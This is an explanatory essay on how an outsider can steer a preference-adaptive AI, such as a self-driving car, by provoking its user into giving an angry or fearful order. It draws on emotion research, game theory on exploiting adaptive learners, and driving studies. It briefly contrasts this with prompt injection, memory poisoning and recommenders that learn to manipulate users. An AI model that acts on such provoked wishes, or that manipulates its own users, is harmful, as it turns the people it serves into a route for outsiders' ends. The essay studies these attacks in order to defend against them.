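# How third parties can steer an AI that follows its user's changing preferences by provoking the user

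## How a provoked user becomes a way to steer an AI

Some AI systems keep revising their estimate of what their user wants and act on the latest estimate. This makes them more useful than systems with fixed settings, but it also lets an outsider with no access to the AI influence it by changing what the user wants.

Suppose a self-driving car adapts its driving style to its passenger. A stranger cuts in front and makes an obscene gesture, and the furious passenger orders the car to close the gap. The car treats the passenger's instructions as the best evidence of how the passenger wants to travel, so it pulls up to within a few metres of the stranger's bumper. The stranger has changed how the car drives without breaking into its software, by provoking a genuine order that the passenger will probably soon regret.

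The user, or principal, is the person an AI acts for. A third party is anyone, other than the user, the AI and its developer, who gains from changing what the AI does. The car in the example is a preference-adaptive AI, which means it updates its estimate of what its user wants and acts on the current estimate. The stranger's gesture is a provocation, an act meant to change what a person wants by arousing anger, fear or another strong emotion. The change it causes, here the passenger's sudden wish to tailgate, is a provoked shift.

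### Fixed goals and current wishes

A system with static alignment keeps the goals it acquired in training, while one with adaptive alignment has a goal closer to "whatever the user wants", so what it pursues changes with the user's preferences. The two behave alike until those preferences change. For example, if passengers wanted gentle driving when the developers trained a self-driving car, a static car will still drive gently when a passenger is bleeding in the back seat, while an adaptive one will hurry.

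That example shows the main reasons for letting an AI adapt to its user. People learn things, their circumstances change, and they often have good reasons for wanting something new. A static system holds them to an earlier view, which may not even have been their own. But when an AI follows its user's changing preferences, anyone who can influence those preferences can also influence the AI. Another driver's obscene gesture can't make a car with a fixed minimum gap follow more closely than that minimum, because the passenger's anger doesn't change the setting.

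Designers can combine fixed outer limits with adaptation inside them, so an AI can be more or less exposed to the attack. Its exposure depends largely on the adaptation rate, which is how much of the way the AI's estimate moves towards the user's latest expressed preference in one step. For example, an angry passenger might order a car that normally stays two seconds behind the vehicle in front to close to half a second. With a rate of one, the order replaces the old estimate and the car closes to half a second. With a rate of one tenth, the same order moves the estimate only to 1.85 seconds.

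The harm can also outlast the provocation. If the car learns from the passenger's order to tailgate, rather than just obeying it once, it may still be tailgating next week, when the passenger has forgotten the incident and doesn't know why the ride has become so rough.

### The four steps

The attack runs as follows:

1. A third party provokes the user.
2. The user's expressed preference shifts: what the user says, chooses or signals differs from what the same person would express when calm.
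3. The AI follows, by obeying the new wish or by revising its estimate and acting on that.
4. The user suffers harm, or the third party gains, or both.

No known experiment follows this chain from provocation to harm. The evidence for its separate links comes from different fields and varies in strength. A preference-adaptive AI follows its user's changing preferences almost by definition, although how fast and how far depends on its design. The psychological evidence on whether provocation reliably shifts preferences in the direction an attacker wants is less clear-cut than the motorway scene suggests.

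*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a counterfactual definition of harm, on which an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. Applied here, the definition compares what happened with what the user and the AI would have done had nobody provoked the user. The user's wishes an hour earlier would be a simpler baseline but a worse one because, as the paper points out, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good. For example, a passenger who reads about a pile-up may ask for a longer gap. This is an endorsed change, meaning one the passenger would stand by when calm and informed. An AI that treated every departure from the old settings as damage would block it too.

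### Who attacks, and what they need

The attacker might be a stranger with a grudge, a rival in a negotiation, a fraudster or an organised political campaign. Any of them can provoke the user without access to the AI, for example by honking a horn, phoning the user or commenting on a post. The attacker needs some luck with timing, because the user has to be provoked while the AI can still act on the resulting wish.

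It helps the attacker to know the user. A former partner knows what enrages the user and, more usefully, what the user tends to do when enraged. A stranger has to rely on things that anger or frighten nearly everybody. The attacker must also know or guess that the AI follows its user's current wishes. It is more useful to know how quickly the AI adapts, which actions it takes without asking for confirmation, and how long it keeps a new estimate of what the user wants. If the AI is a consumer product, the attacker can learn all this without inside information by buying one and testing how it responds to anger.

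Attackers also differ in the behaviour they want. Some want aggression, as when an insulted negotiator tells a bargaining agent to reject a good offer. Others want panic, as when a frightened user orders the AI to move money or sell at once. Paralysis is a less obvious aim but can be just as valuable. A competitor, for instance, may benefit when a worried user forbids an agent to act until a deadline has passed. The psychology matters partly because an attacker who provokes the wrong emotion may get the opposite of what they wanted.

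Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, described the wider issue early on, in a 2018 post about two neglected problems. The first was that well-aligned AIs might corrupt human values by accident, for example by giving people new powers faster than their moral judgement could keep up, or by producing arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The second was deliberate corruption. Dai argued that when many AIs have different owners, each owner has an incentive to use their AI to change other people's values in ways that profit the owner, even if the victims lose more than the owner gains.

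Dai expected the attackers to have the easier job. They can measure success by whether the target starts acting as they wish, and an AI can learn from that measure. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting the user off from all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop the discussion.

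Provoking a user is a smaller, faster version of what Dai described. Dai worried about people whose values stay corrupted, whereas the driver on the motorway can be provoked without an AI and need only stay angry for perhaps thirty seconds. The same asymmetry applies, because it is easy to see whether a provocation worked, and an attacker with an AI could try many and keep the effective ones. One objection is that people can catch their own bad judgements by reasoning them through. Dai replied that this may often be enough against human manipulators but was unlikely to hold under heavier optimisation. A provoked user is even more vulnerable, with little time to reason and probably little wish to.

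### What the attack is not

Most research on manipulation and AI concerns manipulation by the AI itself rather than by third parties. Carroll and colleagues focus on systems that learn to influence people without their designers intending it, such as a recommender that nudges users into a long video series because longer viewing raises its score. They analyse these cases in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. By their definition, a system has an incentive when it can increase its reward in training by changing the user.

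In the provoked-user attack, the third party has the incentive to influence the user. The AI may have no such incentive, so an audit of its training could find nothing wrong. The remedies that Carroll and colleagues review would not help much either. Developers can penalise a system for influencing its user, or optimise it as though its outputs had no effect on the user's state, but here the influence comes from the third party rather than the system's outputs. The attack is also mostly overt, since the passenger knows exactly who made the gesture, even if its purpose is not apparent.

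A second kind of attack hides instructions in what the AI reads, such as a web page or an email, and the AI mistakes them for something its user wants. Memory poisoning plants false wishes in the AI's stored record of its user. In both cases the user never held the planted wish and would disown it immediately if asked, whereas the angry passenger would insist on the order.

A third party can also steer the AI by lying to the user. Suppose a caller tells a customer that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" one. She still wants to keep her money, but she now has a false belief about how to do it, and she would withdraw the order once she learned the truth. The furious passenger has no such mistake to correct, because he can already see the speed, the distance and the other car. A useful test is therefore whether the facts alone would make the user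 withdraw the order. The test will not sort every case cleanly, because real scams tend to combine a false story with fear, and because anger itself may lower a person's estimate of a danger even when no one has said anything untrue.

### Why it does not help to check who gave the order

Much of computer security is about establishing who issued a command. Passwords, voice recognition and cryptographic signatures do this, as does provenance, the record of which source or channel information came from. These checks defend well against planted instructions. But an order from a provoked user passes them, and should, because the user really did give it, so better checks would only make the AI more certain of an order it should doubt.

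The AI lacks information about the user's emotional state and who provoked it. Asking "are you sure?" helps little if the same anger drives the answer. Refusing every order given in anger or fear wouldn't solve the problem, because people sometimes have excellent reasons for those emotions, and it is hard to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. The case for doing more than checking the user's identity depends on the claim that strong emotion temporarily makes people want things they otherwise wouldn't, and that they are bad at noticing this.

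### Hot and cold states

The economist George Loewenstein gave that claim its standard form in *Out of Control* (1996), which set out to explain why people often knowingly act against their own interest. *Out of Control* attributes this to "visceral factors", such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain and drug craving. A person under the influence of such a factor is in a hot state, a temporary condition in which they make different choices than they would when calm, or "cold".

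Later work added that people in one emotional or physical state are bad at predicting what they will want in another. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) reviews several examples. In one, heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as addicts who were about to receive their maintenance dose.

Their own experiment used sexual arousal. They recruited 35 male students at Berkeley and gave each a laptop with questions to answer on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). Eleven answered only while unaroused. Twelve answered first aroused and then unaroused, and the other 12 answered unaroused, aroused and unaroused again, with at least a day between sessions. In the aroused sessions, the program accepted answers only while the student rated his arousal at 75 per cent or more.

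The students gave higher average answers when aroused to 19 of 20 questions about the appeal of sexual activities. Their average answer to whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated was 53 when unaroused and 77 when aroused. Arousal also made them more willing to consider morally questionable behaviour and unsafe sex.

The group most relevant to steering an AI answered the questions three times, first unaroused, then aroused, then unaroused again. Their two sets of unaroused answers did not differ significantly, so the wishes they expressed while aroused had passed. An AI with a high adaptation rate would be prone to act on such short-lived wishes. However, the group had only 12 men, who had aroused themselves on request and answered hypothetical questions, and the study tested sexual arousal rather than anger. In *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the comparison with 91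 men and women, arousal again affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original study.

### Anger, fear and the appetite for risk

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that anger and fear, though both unpleasant, push choices in different directions. An angry person tends to feel certain about what is happening and in control of it, while a frightened person feels neither, and they proposed that people carry these outlooks into new judgements. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found, as their theory predicts, that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and chose cautiously, while angry people estimated risks optimistically and took chances. Angry people's risk estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

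The paper contains four studies. Three measured how angry or fearful the participants generally were. In one of these, 75 students chose between two policies against a disease, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. In another, 601 students rated their chances of experiencing various life events. The third, with 118 participants, found that the gap between angry and fearful people was widest for events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous. Only the fourth study induced the emotions, so it is the most relevant to an attacker, who has to provoke anger in someone who wasn't already angry.

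It is also the study that the main replication left out. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), Lu, Efendic and Feldman preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, then repeated the other three studies online with 780 Americans. Chris Chambers, who handled the peer review, titled his assessment *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (2024), referring to Lerner and Keltner's theory.

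The detailed results support the motorway scene less than "mixed" implies. People with angrier dispositions did prefer riskier options, but the correlation was 0.10, below the 0.12 that Lu and colleagues had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. Fear showed no reliable link with risk preference (a correlation of −0.03). Angrier people were more optimistic overall only when the analysis held fear and happiness constant; without those controls, the correlation was slightly negative. Angrier people were also more pessimistic about bad events, including injury in a car accident.

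Experiments that induce anger resemble the attack more closely. Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, had students write about something that had made them angry and watch a matching film clip. The students then pumped up balloons on a screen. They earned five cents a pump but lost a balloon's earnings if it burst, and they were not told the odds of that happening.

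In Ferrer and colleagues' first experiment, with 106 participants, angry people took more risks than sad and neutral people taken together. A second experiment, with 64 participants, found no overall effect of anger, though men and women responded differently. Across their three experiments, the researchers concluded that anger drives risk-taking significantly more in men, even though the men had not felt any angrier than the women. The angry men also earned more money than the calm men because the task happened to reward risk, so provoking someone can fully achieve the intended shift and still leave them better off.

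Other laboratories have found parts of the same pattern. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, participants who had just seen angry faces gambled more when the choice concerned gains, and those who had seen fearful faces gambled less. *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters et al., 2025) found that emotion from one situation affected later choices, but only in men, and its analysis of participants' reported feelings cast doubt on some claimed links between particular emotions and risk. *Effects of multiple discrete emotions on risk-taking propensity* (Matsumoto and Wilson, 2022) compared five emotions in 307 people and found that emotional arousal in general increased the risks people said they would take. If that is right, fear as well as anger might make a user take more risks.

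*Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012) reports that frightened participants took fewer risks than angry ones when the risk came from a lottery, but more when it came from another person's behaviour. Traffic and negotiation both involve other people, so an attacker who counts on fear to make a user cautious may get the opposite effect in the settings where an adaptive AI is most exposed.

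*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), by far the largest test, found no effect of emotion on risk-taking. It reports an experiment with 7,000 people who watched film clips and then made risky choices for real money. The clips produced large changes in the emotions they targeted but did not change risk-taking, whether compared with one another or with a group that saw no film. This is strong evidence against the idea that any strong feeling makes people more willing to take risks in general, but weaker evidence about anger, which appeared only in a blend with sadness and disgust.

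Like the balloon experiments, it also concerns incidental emotion, meaning emotion unrelated to the choice at hand. The passenger's anger and his order, by contrast, are both about the car in front. An attacker only needs to make him want one particular thing for a minute, not make him bolder in general. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that anger's effects might be especially strong when people weigh the risks of redressing a wrong or deterring another. Tailgating a stranger fits that description fairly well, but their balloon experiments could not test the idea.

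The closest evidence is a survey that Lerner and other colleagues conducted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They measured anger and fear about the attacks in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans, and also induced each emotion. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), people who were mainly angry rated the risk of further attacks lower than people who were mainly afraid, and supported tougher policies. The emotions and the judgements were both about terrorism, and anger brought a wish to hit back as well as a lower sense of danger. But the participants were giving opinions on what a government should do, and had no AI that could act on those opinions for them.

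## What game theory says about provoking and exploiting those who adapt

The psychological evidence leaves open how reliably a provocation changes what people want. Game theorists have studied a related problem, which is how much someone can gain by arranging events when they know that a person or program responds to those events predictably. Three of their results bear on the attack, but all three assume fixed payoffs, meaning that players may change their beliefs or strategies but not how much they value each outcome. An AI that follows its user's changing wishes breaks that assumption, so the results need checking before anyone applies them to it.

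### A message that starts a fight

Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), model two players, A and B, who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. For example, they could be leaders deciding whether to send troops to a disputed border, or negotiators deciding how tough to be. Acting hawkishly lowers a player's payoff by c, which varies from player to player and which the opponent cannot see. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains µ and the dove loses d.

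| Player's own action | Opponent is hawkish | Opponent is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −c | µ − c |
| Dovish | −d | 0 |

If d is larger than µ, a player has more reason to be hawkish when the opponent is more likely to be hawkish. Economists call such actions strategic complements, and they produce spirals of fear. If µ is larger than d, the actions are strategic substitutes, meaning a hawkish opponent gives a player reason to back down, as when two drivers head for the same gap.

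Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who knows A's cost and can only make a public statement. Everybody knows that the extremist wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. With strategic complements, there is still an equilibrium (a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own) in which the statement sets A and B against each other.

An example using their formulas shows how. Let µ be 2 and d be 6, and let each player's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. Without the extremist, players are hawkish when their cost is below 3.33, which happens a third of the time. Suppose A's cost is 4. With a one-third chance that B is hawkish, A expects a payoff of −2 from being dovish and −2.67 from being hawkish, so A stays dovish. After the extremist's statement, B is hawkish 60 per cent of the time. A then expects −3.6 from being dovish and −3.2 from being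 hawkish, so A becomes hawkish.

B reacts because the timing of the statement is informative. The extremist doesn't want to make B more hawkish, so it speaks only when the statement will make A turn hawkish, which in the example means when A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4. B can therefore infer that A is about to turn hawkish, and does the same unless B's own cost is above 6. A foresees this and turns hawkish too. Knowing the extremist's motive doesn't help either player, because each fears the other.

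The extremist also does some damage by staying silent. B then learns that A is not one of the waverers, who would all have stayed peaceful had there been no extremist, and becomes slightly more hawkish. In the example, the extremist speaks only about one time in ten, but the chance that both players are dovish falls from 44 to 36 per cent and the chance that both are hawkish rises from 11 to 18 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of A and B would be better off without the extremist, including the hawkish As who share the extremist's aims.

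With strategic substitutes the same extremist is powerless, because any statement that made B more hawkish would make A back down, which is the opposite of what the extremist wants. How well the extremist knows A also matters, which fits the earlier point that a former partner is a more dangerous provoker than a stranger. An extremist who is guessing may rouse B while A stays dovish, which is the worst outcome for the extremist. Baliga and Sjöström find that this risk is more likely to be worth taking when tension is already high.

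The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorism can always be defeated, because its victims can choose not to respond. In the model, it is a mistake for only one player to refuse to respond, because the A with a cost of 4 then gets −3.6 instead of −3.2. If both players refused, A would get −1.2. But an agreement to refuse is hard to reach. Each player wants the other to be dovish whatever it plans to do itself, so a promise of restraint isn't evidence that a player will show it. Leaders who let a provocation pass may also look weak and lose office.

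### Leading a learner that follows averages

Baliga and Sjöström's players reason about each other's motives, but many programs instead repeat whatever has worked. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a far-sighted player (the optimizer) can earn by playing the same game many times against such a program (the learner).

They compare the optimizer's earnings with its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get in a single round by publicly committing to a strategy and then letting the learner choose its best response. The strategy may be a random mix of actions.

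A learner's regret is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Many popular no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, which means they nearly always play the action that would have earned the most so far.

Deng and colleagues use a small game to show that an optimizer can exploit this habit. Each cell below gives the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.01 represents a tiny bonus whose exact size depends on the learner's algorithm.

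| Optimizer's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants the learner to play Right against Bottom, which pays the optimizer 2, but it cannot get this by committing to a fixed strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no response gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing, is therefore 0.

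Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. During the first half, the learner settles on Left and the optimizer earns roughly nothing. At the halfway point, Left would have earned the learner 5 points in total, Middle −500 and Right 0. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's total drops below zero within about five rounds. Middle is now the learner's best action, but it starts 500 points behind Right and only catches up at the end. So the learner plays Right for about 495 rounds, earning the optimizer 2 points each time. The optimizer averages almost 1 point per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

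The learner had no regret in the ordinary sense, because playing any single action for all 1,000 rounds would have earned no more than the roughly 0 points it got. But it would have earned about 495 points more if it had played Middle every time it played Right. That gain is its swap regret, the most a learner could have gained by following rules of the form "whenever I played this, play that instead".

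Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer facing a learner with no swap regret cannot beat its Stackelberg value, except by an amount that vanishes over time. The proof averages the optimizer's play over all the rounds in which the learner played one particular action, say Right. Because the learner has low swap regret, Right must have been close to its best response to that average. The optimizer could have committed to the same average from the start, so it cannot have earned more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same argument applies to every other action.

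Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to hold the optimizer to the Stackelberg benchmark in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions, since with two actions low regret implies low swap regret. In other games, low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) showed that for any learner that can incur swap regret of R, there is a game in which the optimizer's total exceeds the Stackelberg benchmark by R/2.

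### Extortion, and opponents who will not bend

Deng and colleagues' optimizer has to change its play at the right moment. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a way to profit from an adapting opponent without changing strategy. In the usual version of the game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

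An extortion strategy sets the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. One example cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after the opponent alone defected, 7/26 after the extortioner alone defected, and never after both defected. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's long-run gain above 1 point a round is three times the opponent's. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns the opponent 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both earn 1 point a round.

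The proof uses determinants, which are single numbers calculated from square tables. When both players react only to the previous round, the four outcomes settle into steady long-run frequencies. Press and Dyson show that any weighted sum of the two players' average scores is then proportional to a determinant in which one column depends only on the extortioner's probabilities and another contains the weighted payoffs. The extortioner can choose probabilities that make those two columns match. A determinant with two matching columns is zero whatever the other columns contain, so the weighted sum is also zero, which fixes the ratio between the players' gains. The opponent cannot escape this ratio by remembering more rounds.

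Press and Dyson also simulated opponents that kept making small changes to improve their own scores against an extortioner who sought five times their gain. In all ten runs they plotted, and in many more, the opponent ended up at the outcome the extortioner wanted, with 1.59 points for itself and 3.94 for the extortioner. An opponent that understands the extortioner's strategy can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. But if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only lowers both scores.

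Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead fixed the opponent's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They identified classes of "unbending" strategies against which a greedier demand always earns the extortioner less. By their formula, an extortioner facing one such opponent averages close to 3 points with a fair demand, 2.33 when demanding twice the opponent's gain, and 2.2 when demanding three times the opponent's gain. An extortioner who wants more points will therefore gradually move towards an equal split.

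People are fairly unwilling to give in to extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what their opponent was. Some programs were extortionate and others were generous, designed never to earn more than the student. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did. The toughest extortioner averaged 19.2 cents a round and the most generous program 23.7. Steady mutual cooperation would have paid 30 cents, based on the payoffs listed in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed the data. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortioners and 67.7 per cent against generous programs. Against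 the toughest extortioner, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

This resistance faded under other conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar experiment with 256 students, which varied the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were facing a computer. When they knew and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 2.94 points a round and generosity earned 2.26. The students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred. With only 60 rounds, or with students who didn't know, extortion had no such advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, and that they need time to learn which choices earn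 the most points.

Refusing to give in can also fail because the extortioner won't learn from it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) offered some human players a €10 bonus for outdoing their partners. Their partners punished them by defecting, and without the bonus the extortioners would have earned less than generous players. The extortioners still didn't become more cooperative as the game went on, because the punishment didn't affect the bonus they were playing for.

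### When the payoffs themselves move

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the extremist's statement changes what A expects B to do, but not how much A minds fighting. A furious passenger, by contrast, has learned little or nothing new about how the other driver is likely to behave, but now wants something different. Recent theory mostly holds preferences fixed too. Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, analyses how announcements, leaks and military exercises can provoke an opponent by changing beliefs while preferences stay fixed, but cites earlier work on manipulating other parties' preferences through networks of trust. The claims that follow about preference-adaptive AI are therefore inferences from these models, and nobody has proved them as theorems.

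The danger that provoking one side will drag in the other seems to remain, and may get worse. In one extension of their model, Baliga and Sjöström let a leader gain popularity by responding aggressively to a provocation. Anger could work similarly by making retaliation feel worthwhile. When the popularity gain is large enough, and some technical conditions hold, there is no longer an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the extremist.

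The reassuring result about strategic substitutes fails if an extremist can change A's preferences as well as A's beliefs. Suppose µ is 6, d is 2, costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 10, and A's cost is 5. B is hawkish 43 per cent of the time, so A stays dovish, expecting −0.86 from being dovish and −1.57 from being hawkish. An extremist who can only change beliefs cannot make A hawkish, but one who can make A angry enough to feel the cost as 3 can.

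Judged by the calm cost of 5, this harms A only if B hasn't noticed A's anger. In that case A gets −1.57, which is worse than staying calm. If B has noticed, B will usually give way and A gets −0.2, which is better than staying calm. An angry user's AI could benefit in the same way when opponents see that it won't yield. The user's regret is therefore not enough, in a case study, to show that provoked aggression hurt the user.

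Having no swap regret does not protect a learner whose preferences the optimizer can change. If the optimizer in the earlier game with Left, Middle and Right can provoke the learner into valuing Right at 2 points more than it does when calm, Right becomes the learner's best response to Bottom. The optimizer can then play Bottom in every round and collect 2 points each time. The learner has no swap regret by its new payoffs, but by its calm payoffs it loses a point a round, because Middle would have earned 1 and Right earns 0. Similarly, an AI could respond perfectly to what its user wants now and still do exactly what the attacker intended.

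Having the AI keep separate records for the calm user and the angry one may not fix this. Mansour and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which the learner's payoffs depend on a private "type" drawn at random each round. They found that running a separate low-swap-regret learner for each type is not enough, because in some simple games the optimizer can still beat its benchmark by varying its play. A stricter version of swap regret restores the guarantee, but their model assumes that the optimizer cannot influence the type, whereas a provoker deliberately changes the user's mood.

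The learner studied by Deng and colleagues lost because it gave a long record more weight than current events. An AI that averages its user's wishes over months would have the same weakness. A single outburst would barely affect it, but an attacker who understood the averaging could exploit its slowness, and any limit on how fast the AI adapts has this problem.

### What commitment buys and what it costs

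A player commits by fixing a response in advance, so that later events can't change it. Press and Dyson's extortioner profits from a commitment, and Chen and Fu's unbending player uses one as a defence. The defence still works when the attacker targets the user's payoffs, but for a simpler reason, which is that a fixed limit, such as the car's minimum gap, holds whether or not the attacker learns anything.

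Stopping the provocations themselves is harder. The commitment deters a provoker only if he knows about it, or discovers it by trying, and cares about the result it blocks. A driver who only wants to see the passenger lose his temper still has a reason to provoke him, like Becks and Milinski's players with their bonus. The commitment also has to bind the user. If an angry passenger can switch off the minimum gap as easily as he can order the car to close it, he can give both orders, so the provocation can still work.

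In the prisoner's dilemma, one of Chen and Fu's unbending strategies earns 1.5 points a round against an extortioner who demands twice the opponent's gain, and it holds the extortioner to 2. By Press and Dyson's formula, giving in by always cooperating would earn 2.25 and give the extortioner 3.5, so holding out loses 0.75 points a round. If the extortioner eventually settles for an equal split, both get about 3, which is 0.75 better than giving in. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the fair play that follows lasts longer than the standoff did. A user who meets the attacker once, on a motorway, gets no such later benefit, so the commitment to hold out is justified only by the harm it prevents that day or by its effect on other attackers.

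For an AI serving a user, the bigger drawback of a commitment is that it also blocks endorsed changes. Suppose the user loses 1 point when the AI ignores an endorsed change and 10 when it follows a provoked one, and the AI can't tell them apart. Ignoring all changes is then better if more than one in eleven is provoked. But that proportion depends on the policy. Once attackers learn that the AI ignores sudden changes, many will stop trying, and nearly all the changes it still ignores will be ones the user meant. The commitment will then seem to do only harm, and if the developer relaxes it as a result, attackers will have a reason to try again.

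This is a reason for an AI to commit to a fixed rule only where following a provoked wish would do great harm and ignoring a genuine one would do little, and to adapt freely elsewhere. A minimum following distance is a good candidate, since few passengers have a sound reason to want a half-second gap. A ban on rejecting offers in anger would be a poor one. The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment made extortion unprofitable by turning down money that a pure payoff-maximizer would have taken, and more than half of them reported that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. An agent that ignored its user's resentment and pursued the best available payoff would behave like the opponents in Press and Dyson's simulations, all of which gave in to the extortioner.

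## Driving: a car that takes on its passenger's anger or fear

The motorway example assumed a car that adapts to how its passenger likes to travel and also follows instructions given during the trip. Researchers have built both abilities into simulated cars, and some production cars offer a cruder version, a menu of driving styles.

### How a car learns a driving style

Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, recorded 30 people driving for ten minutes each on a simulated highway. They trained a network to summarise each person's driving style in three numbers and to predict from those numbers the person's speed, following distance, lane changes and score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The researchers could then make the car drive more aggressively than its owner by shifting the numbers towards a higher score.

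They then tested 24 new drivers. On a road with a 55 mph limit, average speeds ranged from 54.5 mph at the cautious end of the scale to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end. More aggressive drivers also changed lanes more often and left a shorter time gap to the car ahead when they did. More than a quarter preferred a car that was more cautious than their own style, and more than a fifth preferred one that was more aggressive.

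In MAVERIC, the researchers adjusted the car's driving style. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the passenger adjust it by speaking. The team had 30 drivers fill out a questionnaire about their background and habits, then drive through 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. From this data, one part of the system learned to turn a driver's profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the driver's long-term style. The team then froze that part, so nothing the passenger says during a trip changes it.

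An instruction such as "I'm in a rush" enters separately and takes effect at once, by correcting the speed and steering the car would otherwise have chosen. To train this response, a language model translated each instruction into a preferred speed, a set of weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and a minimum time to collision (how long the car would take to hit the one ahead if neither changed speed). Experts then reviewed the values. Aggressive instructions got more weight on efficiency and a looser minimum. The results were as follows:

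| Style of instruction | Speed (m/s) | Gap to car ahead (m) | Lane changes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 6.18 | 30.05 | 0.60 | 82.72 |
| Neutral | 6.34 | 27.60 | 0.61 | 82.03 |
| Aggressive | 7.72 | 26.37 | 0.70 | 79.50 |

The driving score falls when the car breaks rules, crashes or fails to finish its route. Aggressive instructions lowered the score only slightly on average, but the loss varied by driver. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction cut one driver's score from 95 to 84, while three others lost two points or less. For the first driver, the car's speed rose from 8.06 to 9.58 metres a second and the gap ahead of it shrank from 18.9 to 17.1 metres. Dividing the gap by the speed gives a headway of about 2.35 seconds before the instruction and 1.79 after it.

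Other designs learn from complaints. In *User-Driven Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people videos of simulated rides and let them object to noise, bumps or distance. After each complaint, their program adjusted how much weight it gave to speed, scenery and road quality, while penalising large departures from the old weights. They added the penalty because they assumed that preferences shift gradually, which is reasonable for scenery. The penalty would also slow the program's response to a provoked shift, which is sudden. However, the program only chose routes and had no control over how closely the car followed others.

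### What an assertive style costs

In *PEDRA*, Tian and Shi represent a driver's style as four margins: the space the driver likes to keep in front, behind, left and right. Their system learns these margins from 5 to 15 minutes of driving and widens them when it detects danger on one side. To see how much style matters, they picked three sets of recordings that differed as much as possible in risk tolerance and trained a profile on each.

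They then froze the profiles and ran them on 220 accident-prone routes in CARLA. They looked separately at 44 routes where the underlying driving program had consistently crashed without any personalisation. They counted collisions and how often the car broke Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for how much room a car needs to avoid causing a crash.

| Profile | Collisions per route, all 220 | Time in breach of the rules, all 220 | Collision rate, 44 risky routes | Time in breach of the rules, 44 risky routes |
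|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk tolerance | 0.32 | 15.5% | 85.3% | 30.3% |
| Moderate | 0.27 | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.0% |
| Low risk tolerance | 0.26 | 3.1% | 53.0% | 7.3% |

Across all routes, the high-risk profile broke the safety rules five times as often as the low-risk one. It was still safer than the driving program with no profile, which had 0.38 collisions per route and broke the rules 22.9 per cent of the time. The gap between the two profiles suggests how much safety a provoker could remove by moving a car from a cautious profile to an assertive one, but it is based on three drivers, and nobody switched profiles during a trip.

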